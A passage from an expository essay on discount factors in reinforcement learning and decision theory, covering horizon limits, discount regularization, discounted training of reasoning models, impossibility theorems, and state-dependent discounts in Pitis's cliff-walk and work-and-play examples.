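where C is the largest number of the form "n+1 choose k". For the worn machine, n = 6, W = 2, M = 1 and C = 35, so any γ above about 0.9964 will do. That corresponds to an effective horizon of 281 days, which is usable.

Randomness makes the problem far worse, because M is raised to the power n − 1. Allamigeon and colleagues give an example showing that this is unavoidable. In one version, an agent can press a button for a reward of 1 or leave it alone for 0. A press leads to a permanent loss of 1 per step if nine events, each with a one-in-ten chance, all occur in a row. Otherwise the system resets. Pressing forever guarantees that loss eventually, so leaving the button alone has the higher average reward. But any one press has only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the loss, so a discounting agent leaves the button alone only if its effective horizon is about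 a billion steps.

Even without chance, Allamigeon and colleagues find problems in which the required horizon grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states.

Longer horizons take more computation. The running time of standard methods grows with 1/(1−γ), and that of some methods that learn from experience grows with its cube. Naik and colleagues add that learning tends to become unstable as γ approaches 1, and that nobody can calculate the Blackwell discount factor of an environment whose dynamics are unknown.

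The worn machine shows part of the difficulty. With γ = 0.999, sending it to the workshop today is worth about 1,990 and sending it tomorrow about 1,989. A learning program has to estimate both values to within about 0.025% to be sure which is better. Most of each value is the same large number, roughly r̄/(1−γ), where r̄ is the average reward. Subtracting an estimate of r̄ from every reward removes most of this shared part and makes the difference easier to detect.

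### A smaller γ as a learning aid

Sometimes a γ well below 1 produces a better policy even when the true objective has no discount. Suppose each reward contains independent noise with variance 1. The noise in the discounted sum then has variance 1/(1−γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99 but only about 5 at γ = 0.9. The longer horizon adds mostly noise if an action's effects all arrive within a few steps, but the shorter one introduces a bias if they arrive later, because it gives them too little weight. Dewanto and Gallagher describe this trade-off as one of the main reasons for using an artificial discount factor.

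A smaller γ can also prevent overfitting, in which an agent learns accidents of the data as if they were real patterns. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed this in 2015 for an agent that estimates transition probabilities from limited data and plans with them. With a lower planning γ, fewer policies can come out as optimal, so errors in the estimates are less likely to lead the agent to a bad one. They found that the best planning γ is often lower than the true one and rises as the agent gets more data. Researchers now call the technique discount regularization.

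That finding is good evidence that γ can be a setting of the training method rather than part of the agent's preferences. The best γ for training changes with the number of observations, and an agent's preferences shouldn't change for that reason.

In 2020 Ron Amit and colleagues proved that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the training objective. They also found limits to the technique, since how well it worked in their experiments depended strongly on the amount of data and how evenly the data covered the states.

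Sarah Rathnam and colleagues explained in 2023 why uneven data cause trouble. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.99. An agent that plans with 0.9 will choose the same policy as one that plans with 0.99 but replaces each estimated transition distribution with a mixture, with 10/11 of the weight on the estimate and 1/11 on a fixed distribution over states. The fixed distribution is the same for every state and action, so it adds the same constant to every option and can't affect which one is best.

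This correction always gives the fixed distribution 1/11 of the weight, as if the agent had added one imaginary observation to an action tried 10 times and 100 to an action tried 1,000 times. A sensible correction would rely less on the fixed distribution where data are plentiful. Rathnam and colleagues got better results by setting the strength of the correction separately for each state and action, and other researchers have used learned state-dependent discounts as a training tool.

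Common practice also fits the view that γ is part of the method. Many programs have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good they are. According to Zhang and Laroche, programmers usually discount in the critic but leave out the factor γᵗ that the actor would need if discounted reward were the objective. They suggest that when the objective is undiscounted, discounting in the critic is a trade-off between bias, variance and how well the network can represent the values.

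### Discounting in language models

Reinforcement learning of language models often does not need γ to keep sums finite. In a common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Each episode has a maximum length, so the expected return is finite even with γ = 1, and it equals the probability of a correct answer.

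In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) set γ below 1 for a different purpose, to shorten the model's reasoning. They discounted the reward for a correct answer more heavily the more reasoning tokens (word fragments) the model produced before answering, but did not discount rewards for correct formatting.

If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the successful attempts, the discounted return is approximately

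p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

when γ is close to 1. The main term is p, and length matters only as a small correction. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest accuracy available to the model and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts on average.

The γ required can be very close to 1. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and uses 1,000 reasoning tokens, while another is right 88% of the time and uses 500. The less accurate policy has the higher discounted return if γ is below about 0.99996.

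Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting substantially shortened answers to GSM8K, MATH and other sets of mathematics problems while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training. They let the discounted models make more attempts during training so that both methods processed a similar number of tokens. Shorter answers therefore need not reduce accuracy for the same amount of computation, but the experiments don't establish this for the same number of attempts.

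The undiscounted baseline supports the view that γ is optional more strongly than the discounted version does, because Ayoub and colleagues interpret the discount as a small penalty on each token. They want shorter answers, so their γ expresses part of the goal, although a separate length penalty could have had the same effect.

### What average reward ignores

Average reward gives no weight to anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. If the owner of the worn machine runs it for a million days before refitting it, her average is still 2 a day, the same as if she had refitted it at once. She loses a million units of output, but that loss averages to zero per day over an endless future. A bonus or a disaster on the first day wouldn't change the average either.

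The problem is worst in tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if we model the end of an episode as a state that gives zero reward forever, every policy has an average reward of zero. A language model that always answered correctly would then have the same average reward as one that never did.

The equation with r̄ fixes much of this, because it counts the total shortfall as well as the long-run average. Each day's delay in refitting the machine now lowers the total reward by 1. We can rank policies by average reward and break ties by the total difference between their rewards. Blackwell optimality is more selective. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example with two policies that both collect a total of 2 and then nothing. Only the one that collects it sooner is Blackwell optimal, so even this criterion slightly favors early rewards.

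### An impossibility theorem

Ramsey wanted to treat all dates alike without ignoring what happens on any of them. The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no utility function on infinite streams can do both. They imposed two conditions:

- The function is Paretian: if one stream is better than another on some date and worse on none, it has higher utility.
- The function is impartial between times: swapping what happens on two dates leaves the utility unchanged.

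Discounting meets only the first condition. Average reward meets the second but fails the first, because an extra reward on a single day does not raise the average.

Streams in which every day is either good or bad are enough to show why nothing meets both. Let each day have a different fraction between 0 and 1, with every such fraction belonging to some day. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream whose good days are those with fractions below p. Let y(p) be the same stream with one extra good day.

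1. Since utility is Paretian, y(p) has higher utility than x(p). There is therefore a gap between their utilities on the number line.
2. Take any q greater than p. The stream x(q) has all the good days of x(p) and infinitely many more. If the extra good day in y(p) is not among them, swap it with one that is. By impartiality, this leaves the utility of y(p) unchanged. Now x(q) is at least as good on every day and better on some, so it has higher utility than y(p).
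3. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p, and no two gaps overlap.
4. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers p than there are fractions, so the gaps can't all fit on the number line.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent in a particular finite MDP needs a discount factor. Such an MDP has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so any ranking of them can be written as a list of numbers. Ranking them by average reward, with ties broken by total difference in reward, satisfies both conditions. The conflict arises when a single function has to score every endless future. Anyone who shares Ramsey's objection to discounting must then either accept a function that sometimes gives an improved future no higher score or do without a utility function.

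## The case for a discount factor that depends on state and action

Someone can accept that discounting expresses her preferences, and that a rational agent keeps to its plans, without accepting that the discount factor must be the same in every situation. She might care less about the future while doing one thing than while doing another. A discount factor Γ(s,a) that depends on the state s and the action a can represent this. At each step, the agent multiplies the value of everything that follows by Γ(s,a), so the weight on a reward several steps away is the product of the factors for the steps before it.

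Strotz's argument and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem do not rule out a discount factor that depends on state and action, because both assume that weights depend only on dates or delays. With such a factor, the weights also depend on which states the agent passes through. The discount factors still multiply along any route, so the Bellman equation holds with one value per state, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

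### The cliff walk

Pitis argues for a variable factor with the example of someone who walks forever along the side of a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. At each step the walker can stay on her path or drop to the one below, but she can't climb back up. The third column gives the utilities Pitis assigns to seven of the walker's options, and the last column gives their values under a fixed γ of 0.9.

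| Starting path | Plan | Stated utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Go down to the low path without delay | 70 | 70 |
| High | Stay one step, then go down | 60 | 60 |
| High | Stay forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle | Go down to the low path without delay | 80 | 80 |
| Middle | Stay one step, then go down | 70 | 70 |
| Middle | Stay forever | 0 | −20 |
| Low | Stay forever | 100 | 100 |

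The stated utilities look reasonable enough. The low path is the best place to be, so she would rather get there sooner, and if she had to stay on one of the other two she would choose the high one. But with γ = 0.9, five of the utilities already determine every reward:

1. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, so each step there must earn 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10.
2. Going from middle to low is worth 80, so that step must earn 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10.
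3. Staying one step in the middle and then going down is worth 70, so staying must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2.
4. Going from high to middle and on to low is worth 70, so the first step must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2.
5. Staying high for one step and then going down is worth 60, so staying must earn 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3.

Staying high forever is worth −30 at −3 per step, and staying in the middle forever is worth −20 at −2 per step. Both values are wrong, and their order is too.

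No other fixed γ below 1 does better. The reward per step must be 60 − 70γ for staying high and 70 − 80γ for staying in the middle, which is 10(1 − γ) higher. Dividing each reward by 1 − γ gives the value of staying forever, so the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more than the high one. With γ = 0.5, staying high is correctly worth 50, but staying in the middle is worth 60 instead of 0. With γ = 0.875, staying in the middle is correctly worth 0, but staying high is worth −10 instead of 50.

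A separate factor for each action solves the problem:

| Action | R(s,a) | Γ(s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Go from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Go from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying high forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying one step before going down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

The stated utilities determine the discount factor for staying high. Going down immediately is better than staying high forever by 20, and a delay of one step reduces this advantage to 10, so the factor is 10/20 = 0.5. On the middle path, the same delay reduces the advantage from 80 to 70, so the factor is 70/80 = 0.875. The other three factors could be different if the rewards changed to match.

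The example shows that an MDP with a fixed γ can't represent these preferences unless its states record more than which path the walker is on. Pitis stipulates the utilities, so the example doesn't show that anyone has such preferences.

### Seven axioms

To find out whether the walker's preferences are rational, Pitis sets out axioms for preferences between "prospects". A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that happens afterwards. Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the date or on what happened earlier, and adds seven axioms:

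- **Asymmetry.** If she prefers one prospect to another, she doesn't also prefer the second to the first.
- **Negative transitivity.** If she doesn't prefer A to B, and doesn't prefer B to C, then she doesn't prefer A to C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which she prefers.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.
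- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** Two policies are equally good if they lead to the same course of events from the starting state, whatever they prescribe for situations that never arise.
- **Dynamic consistency.** She ranks plans for the next step onwards in the same way just before she acts as just after.
- **Horizon continuity.** Suppose she follows one plan for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility of doing this approaches the utility of following the first plan forever.

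Asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity are the usual axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, she ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function U, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The recursion then follows from dynamic consistency:

1. Fix a state s and an action a, and let Π be any plan for what to do afterwards.
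2. Before acting, she ranks such plans by U(s, a then Π).
3. After acting, but before she sees which state s′ she has reached, she ranks them by the expected value of U(s′,Π).
4. By dynamic consistency the two rankings agree, for gambles between plans as well as for the plans themselves.
5. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit. So there are numbers R(s,a) and Γ(s,a), with Γ(s,a) positive, such that

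U(s, a then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′,Π)].

R and Γ convert one utility scale into another, much as we convert Celsius into Fahrenheit. The argument allows this conversion to vary with the state and action.

Koopmans obtained a single γ because he also assumed that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later ones. With a variable discount factor, those trade-offs can depend on later periods, because the first two steps also determine how much weight the later ones get. Time consistency alone therefore does not justify a constant γ, and someone who wants one has to defend the extra assumption.

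The axioms still exclude hyperbolic discounting. If an uneventful day of waiting leaves a person in the same state, the same discount factor applies to every such day, so the reversal in the $100 and $110 example cannot occur, just as with a fixed γ. The hyperbolic agent that stops wanting to exercise once it has bought its gym membership also violates dynamic consistency. Anyone who regards both the agent's earlier and later preferences as legitimate will reject dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality, and the derivation fails without that requirement.

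### Factors above 1

Γ(s,a) can be greater than 1. In a second version of the cliff example, the walker slips to the middle path half the time when she tries to stay high, and the factor for trying is 1.2 instead of 0.5. Suppose she tries to stay high for as long as she can, and goes straight down to the low path once she slips. The value U of this plan satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80),

so U = 182.5.

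If she never slipped, the weights on successive rewards would be 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and their sum would be infinite. But her chance of still being on the high path halves at each step, so the expected weight is multiplied by 0.6 each time. Pitis proves that, for a finite number of states and under a mild technical condition, horizon continuity requires the expected product of the factors to shrink to zero as the horizon grows, as it does here. In this example, any factor below 2 would meet this requirement. At 1.9, the same plan would be worth 2,020.

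A discount factor of 1.2 can't be a survival probability, because it is greater than 1. The walker's original factor of 0.5 could represent an even chance of falling to her death at each step, but 1.2 can only mean that being on the high path makes her care more about what comes next.

Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 derived similar recursions but concluded that the discount factor can't exceed 1. They assumed that every endless sequence of events has a utility, and that all these utilities lie between fixed limits. If an action had a factor of 1.2, its reward would have to be 0, because repeating it forever would otherwise give an infinite sum. But then performing it n times before a sequence worth 10 would give a total of 10 × 1.2ⁿ, which exceeds any limit when n is large enough.

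Pitis replies that many such sequences can't happen. A chess player can't open with the same pawn move again and again, so there is no reason to require a preference about it. Likewise, the walker who slips half the time has no chance of staying high forever. The reply works for these cases, but the disagreement is narrower than it appears, because horizon continuity also forces the discount factor below 1 for any action that an agent can repeat in the same state with certainty.

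Economists have practical reasons to let the discount factor vary. In Hirofumi Uzawa's 1968 model, it depends on how much a person consumes, and economists often use such preferences to model open economies. In other models, outside conditions change people's patience. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, for example, used a temporary factor of 1.02 to study government spending when interest rates can't fall any further.

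The usual convergence proofs do not cover a factor above 1. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, replace the requirement that β (their symbol for the factor) be below 1 with "eventual discounting". For some number of steps n, the expected product

E[β₀ × β₁ × … × βₙ₋₁]

must be below 1, by a margin that holds from every starting condition. They prove that an optimal policy then exists, that the Bellman equation holds, and that standard methods of solving it converge. In many cases the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

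The condition holds whenever the average factor is below 1 if each period's factor is an independent draw, but an average below 1 is not enough if good and bad times persist. Suppose the factor is 0.95 in normal times and 1.02 in a slump, and the economy spends half its time in each, so the average is 0.985. If each spell lasts 10 periods on average, the expected product of the factors eventually shrinks by about 1% per period and the condition holds. If each lasts 100 periods on average, the expected product eventually grows by about 1% per period, because long slumps contribute so much to it.

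*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) gives another proof for problems of this type, in which a finite Markov chain determines the factor. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lets the factor depend on the current state, the action and the next state, which is closer to Pitis's recursion. The simplest sufficient condition in *Dynamic Programming* is that all the factors lie below some number less than 1, though weaker conditions also work.

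*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes what economists have gained from varying the discount factor. The economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith gave consumers different discount factors to reproduce the extreme concentration of wealth, since more patient people accumulate more. This is a good reason to use variable factors in describing an economy, but it has little bearing on whether such factors are rational. In most of these models, people also can't affect their own patience, whereas the cliff walker's discount factor depends on what she chooses to do.

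### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues derive a recursion like Pitis's, but they start from preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They define these preferences without reference to an environment, which only limits which histories can occur.

They keep the axioms of expected utility and add one, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single transition, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A be the history in which t comes first and A follows. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any A and B, the person is indifferent between two gambles:

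- t·A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses. In one, history A might be delayed, and in the other, history B might be. A person who is indifferent between the gambles doesn't mind which history might be delayed, even if she much prefers A to B. When γ(t) = ½, the probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓, and putting t in front of both histories halves the difference in value between them. In general, the difference in value between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the difference between A and B.

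The proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0, write r(t) for the utility of t on its own, and let B be the empty history. The two gambles are then equally good only if

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

The axiom yields a Markov reward and a discount factor that depends on the transition. Conversely, any preference of this form satisfies all the axioms.

The preference thus determines the discount factor, and an engineer is not free to choose it. If going through some valuable transition t twice in a row is worth 1.9 times as much as going through it once, then γ(t) must be 0.9. The preference also determines what kind of task it is:

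| Discount factor implied by the preference | Type of task |
|---|---|
| The same number below 1 for every transition | Discounted |
| 0 for certain transitions that keep recurring | Episodic, since nothing after such a transition affects the value of what came before |
| 1 for every transition | Total or average reward |

Bowling and colleagues compare policies in tasks that never end by asking which has the higher expected sum of rewards over the first n steps, for every sufficiently large n. Without discounting, this ranks policies by average reward and breaks ties by total reward, provided the difference between the totals converges. Pitis's horizon continuity excludes undiscounted tasks that never end, because in such tasks a change of plan in the distant future can matter as much as one made today.

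Bowling and colleagues also include the upper limit of 1 in their axiom, whereas Meyer and Epstein derived it. Without the limit, the axiom is equivalent to a simpler condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022, that A is better than B if and only if t·A is better than t·B. Then γ(t) can be any non-negative number, and it can safely exceed 1 here because every history is finite.

That simpler condition also shows what a variable discount factor can't represent. Suppose a designer wants an agent to turn in opposite directions in two successive states. The better second turn depends on the first, but the condition doesn't allow the first turn to change how the options for the second are ranked, so no choice of γ(t) represents this goal. Bowling and colleagues show that a dislike of variation in the total reward can violate their axiom for a similar reason, since in both cases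 the agent needs to remember something about its past.

### Comparing different starting points

Pitis's axioms require preferences between prospects that start in different states. The walker has to compare staying high forever with staying in the middle forever, but if she is on the middle path, she cannot choose to stay high. Pitis acknowledges that an agent only chooses between prospects that start in the same state, and that preferences over prospects are hard to express empirically.

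Pitis defends the comparison by appealing to a "veil of ignorance", an idea associated with the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. We imagine the agent choosing between prospects before it knows which state it will start in. Pitis adds that an agent's designer actually faces something like this choice, since she can set the agent's internal state to anything she likes. The defence is fair if Γ describes what the designer wants, but weaker if Γ is supposed to describe the agent's own preferences.

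The reversal in the cliff example depends on such a comparison. With γ = 0.9, the three plans that start on the high path are ranked correctly relative to each other, and so are the three that start in the middle. Someone who only watched the walker choose between plans with the same starting point would never see a mistake.

However, we can use gambles to detect a variable discount factor without comparing starting points. Suppose the walker is on the high path and can take a gamble in which she either goes down without delay or stays high forever. By her utilities, this gamble is exactly as good as going down for certain after one step if the chance of going down is 50%, since ½ × 70 + ½ × 50 = 60. On the middle path the required chance is 87.5%, since 0.875 × 80 + 0.125 × 0 = 70. With a fixed discount factor γ, both chances would equal γ, because a delay of one step would multiply the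 advantage of going down by γ on either path, so no fixed γ can fit her preferences.

The comparison does matter for other factors. If we can't compare the two starting points, we can measure the utility of plans that start on the high path in different units. Doubling those utilities would leave every choice the walker actually faces unchanged. The factor for staying high would still be 0.5, but the factor for going from high to middle would rise from 0.9 to 1.8. So for a move the agent can never undo, the size of Γ, including whether it exceeds 1, is meaningless without the veil of ignorance. If the agent can return to a state, the product of the factors around the loop is the same in any units.

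Rewards also lose some of their usual meaning when γ varies. Subtracting 50 from every utility changes no preference, but it lowers the reward for staying high from 25 to 0 and the reward for staying in the middle from 0 to −6.25. These rewards would fall by the same amount if γ were fixed. Because the size of each reward depends on this arbitrary shift, we can't conclude from a reward of 25 that walking the high path is pleasant.

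Small errors in Γ can also have large effects. Pitis notes that raising a discount factor from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards more than 10% more valuable. The right factor also depends on how long a step lasts. Pitis suggests that it may be easier to ask people how much total weight each state should get over all future visits to it, and to use these totals in place of individual factors.

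### Discounts as part of a task description

Computer scientists had begun to use variable discount factors before Pitis gave an argument for them. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the environment, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, from the task. A task consists of a set of policies to consider, a reward function, a discount γ(s,a,s′) between 0 and 1 for each transition, and an "interest" function that determines how much performance from each state matters. Several tasks can share one environment. A discount of 0 gives all later rewards no weight, so a designer can end an episode without adding a special final state.

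White illustrates the approach with a taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination on a small grid. Each step costs 1, except for a successful pick-up or drop-off. Turning costs extra, and twice as much with the passenger on board. White varied the discount at the pick-up:

| Where the special discount applies | Discount there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The act of picking up the passenger | 0.1 (0.99 elsewhere) | Best route, total reward −7.7 |
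| The act of picking up the passenger | 0 | Slightly worse route, total reward −8 |
| Being at the pick-up point with the passenger on board | 0 | The taxi never delivers the passenger |

With a discount of 0 at the pick-up, the taxi ignored which way it would be facing afterwards, so it incurred higher turning penalties later. A discount of 0.1 was enough to make it consider its direction. In the third case, the taxi collected the passenger, then repeatedly left the pick-up point and returned. Each return removed all later penalties from the calculation, so the total penalty appeared lower than for driving to the destination.

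White's discount of 0.1 split a long task into two easier ones. It doesn't mean that anyone cared ten times less about the second half of the trip, because White compared the routes by their total reward. A discount of 0 where an episode really ends is different, because it is part of what the designer wants the agent to do. White's formalism can express both kinds of discount but doesn't distinguish between them.

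The values are well defined even if most transitions have a discount of 1. White assumes that the policy has a unique long-run distribution over states, and that following the policy sometimes leads to a transition with a discount below 1.

### Learning the discount factor

An agent can also learn its discount factors from experience. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to output a discount factor γ(s) between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state.

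If a network is trained to output γ(s) by reducing the agent's prediction error, it can succeed without learning anything about the state. The error is the gap between the agent's estimate V(s) and the target r + γ(s)V(s′), so the network can shrink it by lowering γ(s), which makes the target depend less on the uncertain estimate V(s′). When Wang and colleagues tried this on a navigation task, the discount factors became almost identical across states, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014.

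AdaGamma instead adjusts γ(s) so that r + γ(s)V(s′) matches a five-step return calculated with a separate reference discount. The network can't make this return easier to match by changing γ(s). On the same navigation task, the discount factors now had a mean of 0.971 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for controlling simulated robots, and averaged the scores over five runs:

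| Task | SAC with γ = 0.99 | SAC with the best fixed γ they tried | SAC with AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (SafetyPointGoal1) | 27.82 | 27.96 | 28.25 |
| Two-legged robot (Humanoid) | 5,371 | 6,346 | 6,908 |
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 3,101 | 3,779 | 4,130 |

The comparison with the best fixed γ is fairer, and it shows a clear improvement only on Humanoid. On Ant, AdaGamma leads by 351, but its scores had a standard deviation of 1,155. On the navigation task, its lead in reward is also well within the variation between runs. Its average safety cost there was 29, compared with 53 for γ = 0.99, but safety costs also varied widely.

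Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial on about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. Half received coupon recommendations from standard SAC and half from SAC with AdaGamma. Orders per user rose more in the AdaGamma group throughout the trial, and the overall discount rate was almost the same in both groups, so larger coupon discounts can't explain the difference.

These results are evidence that variable factors can help an agent learn, but they don't show that the factors represent anyone's preferences. The simulated robots were scored on undiscounted total reward, the trial measured the number of orders, and nobody was asked how much they cared about later rewards in different states. Wang and colleagues regard a γ below 1 as part of the method when the aim is to maximize undiscounted reward.

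The learned factors also depend on details of the training method, even when the task and what its designers want from the agent stay the same. On Ant, they averaged 0.973 with SAC (an effective horizon of about 37 steps) but 0.999 with PPO, another standard algorithm (about 1,000 steps). On the navigation task, the average was 0.999 when the reference discount adapted during training and 0.971 in shorter runs where it didn't.

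## What a fixed discount factor can represent once memory is added

No fixed γ could represent the cliff walker's preferences, but her states recorded only which path she was on. If the state also records something about the past, the designer can make the reward depend on it, and a fixed γ can then represent many preferences that seemed impossible to represent.

Pitis gives a test for how much the state has to record. Two histories that end in the same place can share a state if the agent would rank all plans for the future the same way after either one. Otherwise they need separate states. In the gym example, a resolute agent that bought its membership acts differently from one that started at the gym, so those histories need separate states. The test can produce infinitely many states even when the environment has only a few.

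Suppose a reward R at step t should have weight W, but a fixed discount factor γ gives it weight γᵗ. If the designer replaces R with WR/γᵗ, its discounted value is WR. The state only has to record enough to work out W, and in practice one or two numbers are often enough.

### A clock

If the weight depends only on elapsed time, as in W = d(t), the state needs a clock and the new reward is d(t)R/γᵗ. For the gym example, with d(t) = 1/(1+t) and γ = 0.5, this gives:

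| Step | Action | Original reward | d(t) | γᵗ | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buy | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | Exercise | −16 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −16 |
| 2 | Enjoy | 30 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 40 |

At the start, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, the same as before. At the gym, exercising is now worth −16 + 0.5 × 40 = 4 and going home is worth 0. The agent therefore exercises, and the ordinary Bellman equation holds again.

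With γ = 0.9, the new rewards would be −1, −8.89 and 12.35, and the plan would still be worth 1. Every policy keeps its starting value whatever γ the designer picks, so γ no longer measures how much the agent cares about the future. Defending a constant γ because a clock lets it represent hyperbolic weights therefore means giving up the claim that rational people discount at a constant rate.

Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a clock makes memory use grow in proportion to the number of steps. A problem with 100 states and 1,000 steps needs 100,000 values instead of 100. If the task never ends, the programmer has to cut it off somewhere, which makes the values near the cut-off inaccurate. A clock can still be worth adding. On a small grid whose rules changed over time, Chen and Allen's version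 of Q-learning, which keeps separate values for each step, found the best routes, while ordinary Q-learning did not.

### A running product or total

With a state-dependent factor Γ(s,a), W is a running product, so the agent can keep track of it by storing one number, z. The agent starts z at 1, multiplies it by Γ(s,a)/γ after each step, and collects a reward of zR instead of R.

On the high path, the cliff walker had a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5. With a fixed γ = 0.9, each step there multiplies z by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556, so she earns 25, then 13.89, then 7.72 and so on. Discounted at 0.9, these rewards sum to 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50, which is the utility Pitis gave to staying on the high path forever. The other six utilities also match.

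Unlike the clock, z never changes which action is best, because it multiplies all later rewards equally. The walker can ignore it when she acts and needs it only so that her rewards are correct. A designer who can use Γ(s,a) directly gets the same preferences with three states and no stored number, which is a good practical reason to do so.

Memory can also represent an attitude to risk. Suppose an agent values a total reward of x at √x, and must choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 9. If it has received nothing so far, it prefers the certain 4, which has an expected value of 2 compared with 1.5 for the gamble. If it has already received 16, it prefers the gamble, which has an expected value of 4.5 compared with 4.47. No discount factor can produce this switch unless the state records past rewards. Moghimi and colleagues add such a record, which they call the stock, and use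 it to plan for agents with many different attitudes to risk and delay. In a task that ends, the designer can set the reward at each step to the increase in √x divided by γᵗ.

### Work and play

An agent may also have several objectives with different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, discounted with γ = 0.5 because she cares mostly about having fun today. A day of work earns 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9 because the benefits of work come later anyway. She values a plan by adding the two discounted sums:

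| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, she gets the same totals and plays again. She therefore always plays, which is the worst of the four plans. Each objective has a constant discount factor and is time-consistent on its own, so the inconsistency comes entirely from adding them together.

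A state-dependent factor doesn't help, because there is only one state. Suppose some R and Γ represented her preferences on the first day. She prefers playing once and then working to always working. Adding a day of play before both plans multiplies their values by the same positive factor Γ(play) and adds the same reward R(play), so their order can't change. She would then have to prefer playing twice to playing once, but she values playing twice at 3.18 and playing once at 3.20.

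### An impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose each objective satisfies the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency. We want a combined preference that satisfies them as well, and that also meets these conditions:

- **Pareto indifference.** If every objective ranks two prospects equally, so does the combined preference.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The method of combining works for any objectives, whatever their discount factors.
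- **Sensitivity.** Every objective can make a difference to the result.

If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no combined preference meets all the conditions. The proof for two objectives goes as follows:

1. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the combined value must be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, apart from a constant, with the same weights everywhere.
2. Fix a state and an action, and find two plans for what to do afterwards that are equally good for objective 1 but differ by D for objective 2. Such plans exist if the objectives rank three policies in opposite orders, because some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one for objective 1, and in general not for objective 2.
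3. Before the action, the difference for objective 2 is γ₂D, so the combined values differ by w₂γ₂D.
4. After the action, the combined values differ by w₂D. By dynamic consistency, the combined preference has some discount factor γ_Σ of its own for this step, so before the action they must differ by γ_Σw₂D.
5. Therefore γ_Σ = γ₂. Swapping the two objectives gives γ_Σ = γ₁, which is impossible if γ₁ and γ₂ differ.

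The theorem covers both fixed and state-dependent discount factors. Objectives that share the same discount factors can be added without trouble. Pitis notes that researchers who merged several reinforcement learning tasks had assumed, without justification, that the discount factors were equal.

Economists had found related results for groups. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that if a group's preferences respect those of its members, ignore history and are time-consistent, they can be stationary only if all members discount at the same constant rate. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) considers people who must share one stream of consumption. If they differ at all in time preference, every efficient way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless one person dictates the outcome.

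### Letting the weights change

The proof fails if the weights after the action can differ from the weights before it. Pitis therefore lets them depend on history. After each action, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor:

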